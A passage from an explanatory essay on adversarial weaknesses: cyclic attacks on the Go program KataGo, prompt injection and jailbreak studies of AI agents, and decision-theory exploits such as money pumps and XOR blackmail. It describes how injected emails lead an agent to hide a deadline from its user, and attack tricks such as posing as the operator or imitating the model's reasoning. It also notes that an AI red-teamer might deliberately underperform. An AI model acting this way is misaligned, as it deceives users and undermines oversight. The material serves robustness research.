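Their second repair was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games and against itself in the rest, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but it still often lost to the adversary that was then trained against it. The training also made it somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against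 it when both used 4,096 visits.

The third repair was a new kind of network. KataGo and its rivals used convolutional networks, which build a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two games out of three against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played the new program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The new program became more vulnerable to the original adversary as its ordinary play improved.

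The table gives the results that Tseng and colleagues report for each new attack. Where it lists two figures for search, it lists the win rates in the same order.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Narrow cyclic | 4,096; 65,536 | 65%; 27% | 13% |
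| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Large cyclic | 4,096; 65,536 | 75%; 56% | 9% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, from the last round | 4,096; 65,536 | 59%; 42% | 26% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, leaving many stones open to capture | 512; 4,096 | 81%; 4% | 5% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, passing on the first few moves | 512; 4,096 | 91%; 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

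The last figure is so high because the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training, while the adversary's total includes all the compute used for the original attack. Retraining the adversary for the new opponent took 409 GPU-days.

### Why self-play leaves the gap

Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play produce a player that nobody can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game. If KataGo wrongly evaluates rings as safe, so does the copy it plays against. Neither side tries to capture a ring, so neither loses one, and training doesn't correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suspect something like this, because a program has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way.

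One of their failed experiments fits this explanation. They trained an adversary that started as a copy of KataGo rather than as a random or already adversarial network. It made no progress over 50 million training steps, although their other adversaries had visibly improved by then. A longer run might have succeeded.

Self-play is the leading suspected cause of the weakness, but this has not been confirmed. The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, but every program tested was both a deep neural network and trained by self-play or something close to it. The cause may therefore be deep learning in general, as Tseng and colleagues accept. A better test would be to train an equally strong program in another way, such as against a varied population of opponents, and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues recommend such methods but did not try them.

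### Is KataGo superhuman?

KataGo is clearly stronger than the best human players in ordinary play. In 2026, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start. He does not seem to have used the cyclic attack. Pelrine, who is not a professional, used that attack to beat a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Ratings put all players on a single scale, so someone who beats a strong player should also beat a weak one. They cannot capture the adversary's results, because it beats a strong program but loses to weak players. This exception arises at the top of the scale, although some researchers had argued that such exceptions become rare in games like Go as skill increases.

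Tseng and colleagues treat human-robustness as the test of whether a system is consistently superhuman, and none of the programs they attacked comes close to passing it. A person who knows only the basics of Go could step in at the right moment and save the game for the program. This stricter sense of "superhuman" seems more useful for safety, because an adversary will look for situations where a system performs far below its average. The ordinary sense is fine for someone who wants to analyse a game or find a good opening.

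### One flaw or many?

Nearly all the successful new attacks were cyclic. They differed in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who had learned to stop one would almost certainly be able to stop the rest, but the programs could not. They trained on many examples in which a ring decided the game, and learned to handle them without learning what they had in common.

If most of the attacks exploit a single missing concept, defenders could remove most of them at once with a training method that taught the concept. Adding more examples of the same kind seems a slow way to teach it, though Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might work.

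The evidence does not show that rings are KataGo's only serious weakness. Most of the new adversaries began as copies of older ones that already used the cyclic attack, which gave them a head start in finding it again. The researchers started two others from an earlier version that had not yet discovered it. One still found a cyclic attack, and the other found the gift attack. The passing trick exploited a third kind of weakness, though it worked only against a program that searched very little. An adversary's findings depend a good deal on where it starts, so a search that always begins in the same place may keep finding the same weakness.

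### Did the defences help?

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the work, stresses that beating the defended programs took more computing than beating the original KataGo. The attacks also became less reliable. The original adversary won 72 per cent of games against KataGo at ten million visits, while the best attack on the May 2024 version won 56 per cent at 65,536 visits. Two of the three attacks on the iterated defender almost stopped working at 4,096 visits.

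Defending against a known attack also takes little compute. Over the nine rounds of iterated training, the researchers used 282 GPU-days on the defender and 5,114 on the adversaries, about 18 times as much. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

But the attacker adapted last in every test, and the computing required was never prohibitive. The attack on the May 2024 version took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7 per cent of the computing that went into that program. That figure applies to an attacker who already has an older adversary to build on, and the researchers have published theirs. One attack on the iterated defender reached a 60 per cent win rate at 256 visits faster than the original adversary did against the original KataGo.

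People could carry out some of the new attacks too. Pelrine reproduced the large cyclic attack fairly easily against the December 2023 version. He needed many attempts to reproduce the narrow one when the program searched with 512 visits, and the gift attack worked for him only against a program that hardly searched.

In 2026 the KataGo project released transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for cyclic attacks. The earlier experiment suggests that a transformer alone will not remove the flaw, but the program it tested was small and had little training. Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's finding that a network combining convolutional and transformer designs was more robust on a set of cyclic positions,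 though still vulnerable. Determining whether KataGo's new networks still have the flaw would require training a new adversary against them.

### How far the case reaches

Go programs show that a system can be far better than people at a task and still have a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly with little effort. In some ways the game favours the defender. The adversary can only place stones or pass, and KataGo trained from the start against an opponent that was trying to win. Go is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so becoming harder to exploit need not conflict with playing well, though it can in other tasks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings. Wang and colleagues are more cautious and allow that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

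The experiments also gave the attacker two large advantages. The victim could not learn from its losses, so the same attack could beat it a thousand times. A human professional would probably fall for the cyclic attack once or twice at most. The adversary could also query the victim's network at any time, and it played about a million training games. Few attackers could do that to a system someone else controls, unless its owner had published it, as KataGo's owner has.

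Overseers can query copies of their own system freely, but the exploit has to work later on a system that may have changed. An exploit can quickly stop working, as when the cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent after one update. It can also transfer poorly to other systems, and the same adversary had low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's successes suggest that an exploit transfers better when somebody understands why it works.

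KataGo also has no way to recognize that a weak player who keeps building a wall may be setting a trap, because its search assumes that the opponent plays as KataGo would. It cannot read about the cyclic attack or decide to check rings of stones more carefully. Language models can do the equivalent of both, so they are a different test of whether narrow weaknesses last.

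## Hijacked instructions, and whether stronger models resist them

A language model can learn about its own weaknesses by reading, but attackers can also use text to manipulate it. AI agents sometimes follow instructions written by a stranger, and making the agents more capable doesn't reliably fix this.

### How prompt injection works

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a file editor. It receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and every page or message it opens as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is only a learned behavior, and a prompt injection can override it.

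*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email looks like marketing but contains an attacker's instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does both and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary. The user has no reason to suspect anything and misses the deadline.

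This attack relies on the agent's skill. The attacker supplies only the goal, and the agent has to find the right message, use the email tool correctly and write a believable summary. A less capable agent might have failed at one of these steps. The weakness also does little harm in ordinary use, since an agent that never encounters hostile text works normally.

This is an indirect injection, because the instructions arrive in material from a third party. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the operator's rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developers trained it to refuse, such as making a weapon. A model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks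 succeeded, compared with 3.77 per cent of indirect ones.

### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan AI has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 per cent.

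Many of the successful attacks exploited the model's difficulty telling who had written what. Some were disguised as new orders from the operator. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the model seemed to have already approved the action, or made it look as if a new session had begun under different rules.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single attempt, the attacks produced 20 to 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100 per cent for most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones.

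In the second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, a successful attack usually also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Overall, about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2 per cent in the second. The first competition included direct attacks and the second required concealment, so the similar rates do not show that models made no progress. Participants in the second competition knew more than most real attackers would, because they could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. However, they could not follow up once the agent had replied, and more skilled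 attackers might have done better.

Capability did not reliably protect models in either competition. The organisers of the first compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Giving models more time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. In the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, and the most vulnerable model was highly capable.

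### Other tests of capability and robustness

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, found that greater capability can make agentic systems less robust to attack. They built five teams of cooperating agents for jobs such as booking travel and writing software. They then instructed one agent to manipulate the others into a harmful action while appearing to do its normal job. They tried different agents in this role and counted an attack as successful if it worked with any of them.

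The success rate was 67.6 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 81.7 per cent for one with 70 billion. It was 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 75.5 per cent for the more capable GPT-4.1. But Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had the lowest rate of the eight models tested, at 40.1 per cent.

The traitor ran on the same model as its victims, so a more capable team also faced a more capable attacker. Another of their tests avoided this problem by replacing the traitor with a fixed instruction added to the user's request. The larger Llama model still did worse, with the attack succeeding 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for the smaller one. The larger model may simply be better at following instructions, including hostile ones. The smaller one may also have attempted the hostile instruction and failed, in which case its apparent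 robustness would disappear as it became more competent.

Two other studies looked at disturbances not tailored to the model. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one on professional work in finance, consulting and law and the other on using software. They repeated each task with some information missing, redundant or wrong, while keeping the task solvable. Scores fell by an average of 21.8 per cent on the professional tasks and 26.4 per cent on the software tasks.

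On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but with only ten models the overall trend was not statistically significant. Models of similar capability could also differ greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on an index of general capability, yet Pro lost 4.4 per cent of its score on the professional tasks and Flash lost 46.6 per cent.

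Xu and colleagues also examined 30 cases in which Flash had completed the original task but failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its information. An agent this unsuspicious is likely to be easy to hijack. But Flash had lost the most on the professional tasks, so other models may be more alert.

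Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied how mislabelled examples affect language models. A model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, such as texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Zhang and colleagues swapped some of the labels and measured the largest share of wrong ones at which a model still classified at least 70 per cent of new texts correctly. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters could tolerate 44, 51 and 59 per cent wrong labels, respectively.

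They also proved that, for a simplified one-layer network, the largest change in the task it can safely tolerate grows at least in proportion to √m, where m measures the network's capacity. Quadrupling the capacity would double that guaranteed tolerance. The real models followed this pattern only loosely. In a test with four examples, the 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one with 7 billion. None of the 21 models in the study had more than 7 billion parameters. Those that learned poorly from correct examples had almost no tolerance for wrong ones. A model that stays accurate when most of its examples are wrong must also be relying on something besides those examples, presumably what it learned in training.

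| Study | Models and tests | Source of the trouble | Does capability go with robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 22 models, 44 scenarios | Human adversaries | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models, 41 scenarios | Human adversaries | Weakly |
| Nöther and colleagues | 8 models, 238 harmful actions | An AI adversary running on the same model | Often the reverse, but a reasoning model did best |
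| Xu and colleagues | 10 models, 50 tasks | Disturbances | Weakly, and perhaps by chance |
| Zhang and colleagues | 21 models of up to 7 billion parameters | Disturbances | Yes, with exceptions |

Capability might help more against disturbances than against adversaries, because an adversary who fails can try something else, while a disturbance stays the same whichever model receives it. A model that resists nine attack methods out of ten would usually pass a test that picked one at random, but an adversary who tried all ten would still beat it. The evidence for this difference is thin because the studies used different models and different measures of capability.

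### What targeted training can do

Developers can also train models specifically to resist injections, and this seems to matter more than general capability. Of the three GPT-5.6 models in the August tests that TechRepublic reported, the flagship, Sol, had the highest attack success rate on indirect injections, at 3.77 per cent, followed by Terra at 3.32 per cent and Luna at 2.94 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI released the following month, did far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an AI system that searches for successful attacks, and expanded this training for Astra. Because Astra was also more capable than Sol, the comparison cannot show exactly how much of the improvement came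 from the training.

An outside test found a smaller improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its competitions in the first half of 2026 to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol, a threefold reduction. The two tests measure different things, but part of the gap between their results may be due to practice, because OpenAI's own test uses attacks from GPT-Red. The Gray Swan attacks also predate Astra, and people who could study Astra and adapt to it would probably succeed more often.

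OpenAI also tested how the models responded to instructions they found on their own. It gave an agent a browsing task in an environment with no internet access, where the agent could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of trials. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of trials but never followed the instructions.

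Anthropic's models have also improved. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios for browser agents, and its failure rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were a fair sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged prompt injection may never be fully solved.

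### The gap between attacker and target

The studies above mostly concern how robustness depends on the target's capability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, looked at the attacker's capability too. They had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four methods that imitate human attackers. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

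They measured general capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues put exam scores and success rates on a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 1:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is the attacker's score on this scale minus the target's. The median trend across targets was

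logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 0.898 on the exam. Against a model that scores 0.80, the gap is about 0.79 and the formula predicts a success rate of 64 per cent. The predicted rate falls to 31 per cent against a model that scores the same as the human, 11 per cent against one that scores 0.95, and 0.7 per cent against one that scores 0.99. If the trend continued, people using these methods would have little chance against a model much more capable than they are.

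The formula may overstate how safe such a model would be. At a gap of −3.5 it predicts a success rate of about 0.1 per cent, but Panfilov and colleagues report only that observed rates beyond this gap did not exceed 20 per cent. Four early Llama models were also much more robust than expected from their exam scores, probably because of their safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

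These were jailbreaks, and capability may help less against injections. A jailbreak asks for something harmful, so a model that understands the request better is more likely to recognise the harm. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, such as marking an email as read, which users often want done. The model then has to notice that the instruction came from the wrong person.

The result also depends on the attacker having only general ability. The Go adversary that beat KataGo was a far weaker player, but it had trained specifically against KataGo for about a million games. Panfilov and colleagues accept that specialised training might turn a weak language model into a much stronger attacker than its exam score would predict, although such attackers have so far tended to transfer poorly to newer targets. People can also learn from one another. The attack methods they discover often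 work on many models, and automated searches fail to find some of them.

Trying to outwit a more capable system in conversation therefore looks like a poor way to oversee it. Overseers would do better to use advantages that don't depend on being cleverer, such as access to the system's internal parameters and the freedom to practise on copies. They could also use another AI as the attacker, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. But this attacker would need to be about as capable as the target, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that it might deliberately underperform, so overseers would have to find out whether they could trust it.

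A deployed model can also become easier to attack without changing, because the freely available models that attackers can use against it keep improving. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

### Success rates and the cost of an attack

An attack that works only 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At the same success rate, whether an attacker keeps trying depends on what each attempt costs. A success takes 100 attempts on average. At 10 cents each, they cost about $10, which is trivial to someone who hopes to steal $10,000. At $1,000 each, they cost about $100,000, and the theft is not worth attempting.

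Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that level. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts added little once the easy ones had been breached. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. An average success rate can therefore misrepresent how hard a particular target is to attack, in either direction.

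Across the whole competition, however, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

Traditional computer security often measures a system's strength by the effort needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks in *Risk Under Pressure*. They point out that if a test allows ten attempts, the success rate is 100 per cent whether a model is jailbroken on the first attempt or the tenth. They instead counted the arithmetic operations an attack used before it succeeded on half of the harmful requests.

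The experiment compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 model under two attacks. One used the model's internal parameters to search for text that would make it comply with a request, and the other, which needed less computing, put the request into ready-made templates. The table shows how many trillion operations each attack needed to reach a 50 per cent success rate, and its success rate within ten steps.

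| Model size (parameters) | Expensive attack: computing | Expensive attack: success | Cheap attack: computing | Cheap attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The expensive attack cost 20 times as much against the largest model as against the smallest, while the cheaper one cost only 2.8 times as much. Larger models therefore gave much less protection against the cheaper attack.

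Even the 20-fold increase in computing overstates how much harder the larger model was to fool. The model has 14 times as many parameters, so running it once takes about 14 times as much computing. The more compute-intensive attack therefore probably needed only about 1.4 times as many steps. Computing for the less intensive attack rose less because, by the formula Ehghaghi and colleagues use, most of it went into checking whether each attempt had worked, and the checking program stayed the same size.

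An attacker may also be able to save computation by developing an attack on a small model and using it on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the compute-intensive attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting text on Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. It worked on 15 per cent of the requests, and more computation barely raised this figure.

Safety training did not increase the compute needed for every attack. The compute-intensive attack reached 50 per cent success within ten steps against a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training, using 189 trillion operations, but never did so against the standard version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the version with additional training had learned to resist attacks written in ordinary language, whereas this attack produces strange strings of text unlike anything the model had trained on. They tested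 only small models. They also did not adapt the attacks to the defences, so a determined attacker might have needed less compute.

Each failed attempt uses computing power and may also expose the attacker. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and that a monitor catches 5 per cent of the failures. An attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or gets caught would succeed only about 17 per cent of the time, even though the model is no harder to fool.

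## Weaknesses in choosing: predictors, copies and blackmail

An agent that never obeyed a stranger's instructions could still lose to an adversary if it had a faulty rule for choosing between actions. Casper takes several of his candidate Achilles heels from a long philosophical dispute about two decision rules, causal and evidential decision theory. The two recommend the same action in nearly all everyday decisions, but they can disagree when someone can predict the agent's choice. AI systems are unusually exposed to prediction because anyone with a copy of a system can run it to see what it does.

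### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted the choice. She put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

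| | Agent takes only the closed box | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expected one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Predictor expected both | $0 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule in Casper's banana example, which recommends the act that would be the best news. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, and taking both is strong evidence that it is empty, so the expected winnings are:

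Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best effects. Suppose the agent thinks the closed box is full with probability q. Nothing it does now can change q. Taking the closed box alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. An agent that follows CDT therefore takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

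Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between EDT and CDT in symbols. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility U of agents who actually do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent do a.

With these prizes, EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that people could really set up a problem with such modest predictions, and argues that taking both boxes would be rational in it. Philosophers have not reached a consensus after 57 years. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) cites a survey of philosophers in which about 31 per cent favoured two boxes, 21 per cent favoured one, and most of the rest gave some other answer.

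### A money pump against causal decision theory

An agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem wins less than it could have, but loses nothing it already had. Casper describes a game in which a CDT agent loses money every time. A predictor with access to the agent's source code offers it two boxes, A and B. She puts a debt of $1 in the box she expects it to take and $3 in the other.

Let p be the agent's probability that she expected it to take A. Since the boxes are already filled, a CDT agent values them at:

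A: p × (−$1) + (1 − p) × $3 = $3 − $4p

B: p × $3 + (1 − p) × (−$1) = $4p − $1

These two values add up to $2, so the better box always looks worth at least $1. If p is 0.9, for example, A looks worth −$0.60 and B looks worth $2.60, so the agent takes B. But the predictor has foreseen this reasoning, so B contains the debt. After 100 rounds the agent has lost $100, although it expected to gain at least $1 each time.

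Knowing that the predictor has never been wrong doesn't help the agent. Her record shows that the agent's choices are correlated with losses, but CDT ignores this because the choice does not cause the contents of the box. After taking B, the agent will realise that B probably holds the debt and regret its choice, as it would have if it had taken A.

Casper's version has a gap, because the agent decides whether to play before it picks a box. A CDT agent that looked ahead would forecast its own later choice as it would any other event, expect to lose a dollar, and decline to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, close this gap by combining the two decisions. In their game, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and she is right 75 per cent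 of the time. A box he buys therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time, and he loses an average of 25 cents. But at most one box is empty, so he must give at least one of them a 50 per cent or better chance of holding $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so if he follows CDT, he buys a box.

The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50 per cent if she adjusts the prize. If she is right 55 per cent of the time and sets the prize at $2.10 instead of $3, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

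They also turn the game into a Dutch book. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. This guarantees him a loss of 20 cents, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict, but CDT never gives him a positive reason to do so, because a coin toss can look no better to him than the better of the two boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a similar agent trying to avoid Death, who has predicted which of two cities it will be in tomorrow. For $1 the agent could buy a truly random coin that would give it a 50 per cent chance of survival. It declines because, by CDT's calculation, it already has at least that chance. Tossing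 a coin would also fail if the seller emptied both boxes whenever she saw the buyer do it.

Exploiting CDT does not always require a predictor. Casper retells a case in which smoking is worth $1 to people without a certain lesion and −$1 to people with it, and not smoking is worth nothing. More than 75 per cent of smokers have the lesion, and more than 75 per cent of non-smokers lack it. A CDT agent that thinks it probably lacks the lesion will smoke. Having smoked, it concludes that it probably has the lesion, and accepts a bet that pays 50 cents if it does and costs $1.50 if it does not. It loses 50 cents in total whether or not it has the lesion. The exploit works only on an agent that decides one step at a time, because planning both steps together would reveal the sure loss.

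### XOR blackmail against evidential decision theory

EDT agents avoid all these losses, but someone can exploit them by bringing them carefully chosen news. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the original example, in which a researcher blackmails an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market and whose source code the researcher has. Yudkowsky and Soares's later version involves a house instead.

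A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not pay. Logicians call this kind of condition an "exclusive or", or "XOR". The letter explains all this, and she knows it is true.

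| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter arrives; she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose she follows EDT and has just opened the letter. She can be certain that she has no termites if she pays, and that she has them if she refuses. Losing $1,000 is much better news than losing $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying cannot change whether the house has termites, which was settled before the letter arrived, so a CDT agent refuses. If one house in 100 has termites, people who would pay lose an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000.

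Defenders of EDT have two standard replies to cases like the gene that causes both a disorder and a love of bananas. The tickle defence is that a person can notice her own craving, which is already evidence that she has the gene. Eating the banana adds no further evidence, so she may as well eat it. The ratification defence is that she should choose only what she would still endorse if she knew she was going to choose it. If she knew she was going to abstain, she would conclude that she probably lacked the gene, and would then see no reason to abstain.

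Casper, following Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that neither defence works against XOR blackmail, because the letter links termites to the payment and not to any craving that might lead to it. Even if a homeowner knew her own mind perfectly, paying would mean no termites and refusing would mean termites. She would also ratify her choice to pay, because knowing that she was about to pay would give her no reason to switch to refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she can escape only by being so certain of refusing that she gives paying a probability of zero.

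As Casper says, this argument depends on the link being perfect. Without either defence, an EDT agent would pay even a fairly unreliable blackmailer. If the blackmailer predicted correctly 90 per cent of the time, the chance of termites would be about 0.1 per cent for a homeowner who got the letter and paid, and about 8 per cent for one who got it and refused, a difference worth about $82,000. But an agent that already knew it was inclined to pay could work out what the blackmailer had probably predicted, so going on to pay would give it little more evidence about the termites. The tickle defence might then work again. Real blackmailers make mistakes, so XOR blackmail is probably a weaker threat to a self-aware EDT agent than the two-box games are to a CDT agent.

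### Do these losses show irrationality?

Defenders of each theory dispute that these cases show a weakness in it. A common argument against CDT is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who take both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, that people who took both boxes and got only $1,000 were choosing between $1,000 and nothing, so they did as well as they could. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people, and rational people can hardly be blamed for getting less.

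This reply works less well for Oesterheld and Conitzer's game, where the buyer could have kept his money by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to rescue CDT. The buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to in advance, which avoids the sure loss of 20 cents but not the average loss of 25 cents. Or, instead of assigning exact probabilities, he could judge each box by the worst probability he considers reasonable. He would then buy nothing, and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

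EDT's defenders can point out that, among people who receive the blackmail letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and everyone who refuses has termites. An EDT agent that considered the matter before any letter came would also commit itself to refusing, if it could, because its expected loss would be $10,000 rather than $10,990. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that EDT can justify such reversals, since the same choice can be evidence for different things once the agent has seen more. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with EDT's critics that it leads people to manage the news irrationally, but say that Newcomb's problem does not show this, because better theories also recommend taking one box.

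Part of the trouble, as Sjölander complains, is that people rarely say what they mean by one theory doing better than another. Casper defines it by asking which theory an agent that wanted to maximise its utility would commit to in advance. Both theories fail this test.

The blackmailer gets his $1,000 whichever side is right, but the dispute affects how long such a weakness would last. An agent that considered paying rational would see no flaw to fix. Casper notes that a CDT agent, by contrast, would rewrite its own code to stop using CDT if it could do so before a Newcomb predictor examined it.

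### Updateless and functional decision theory

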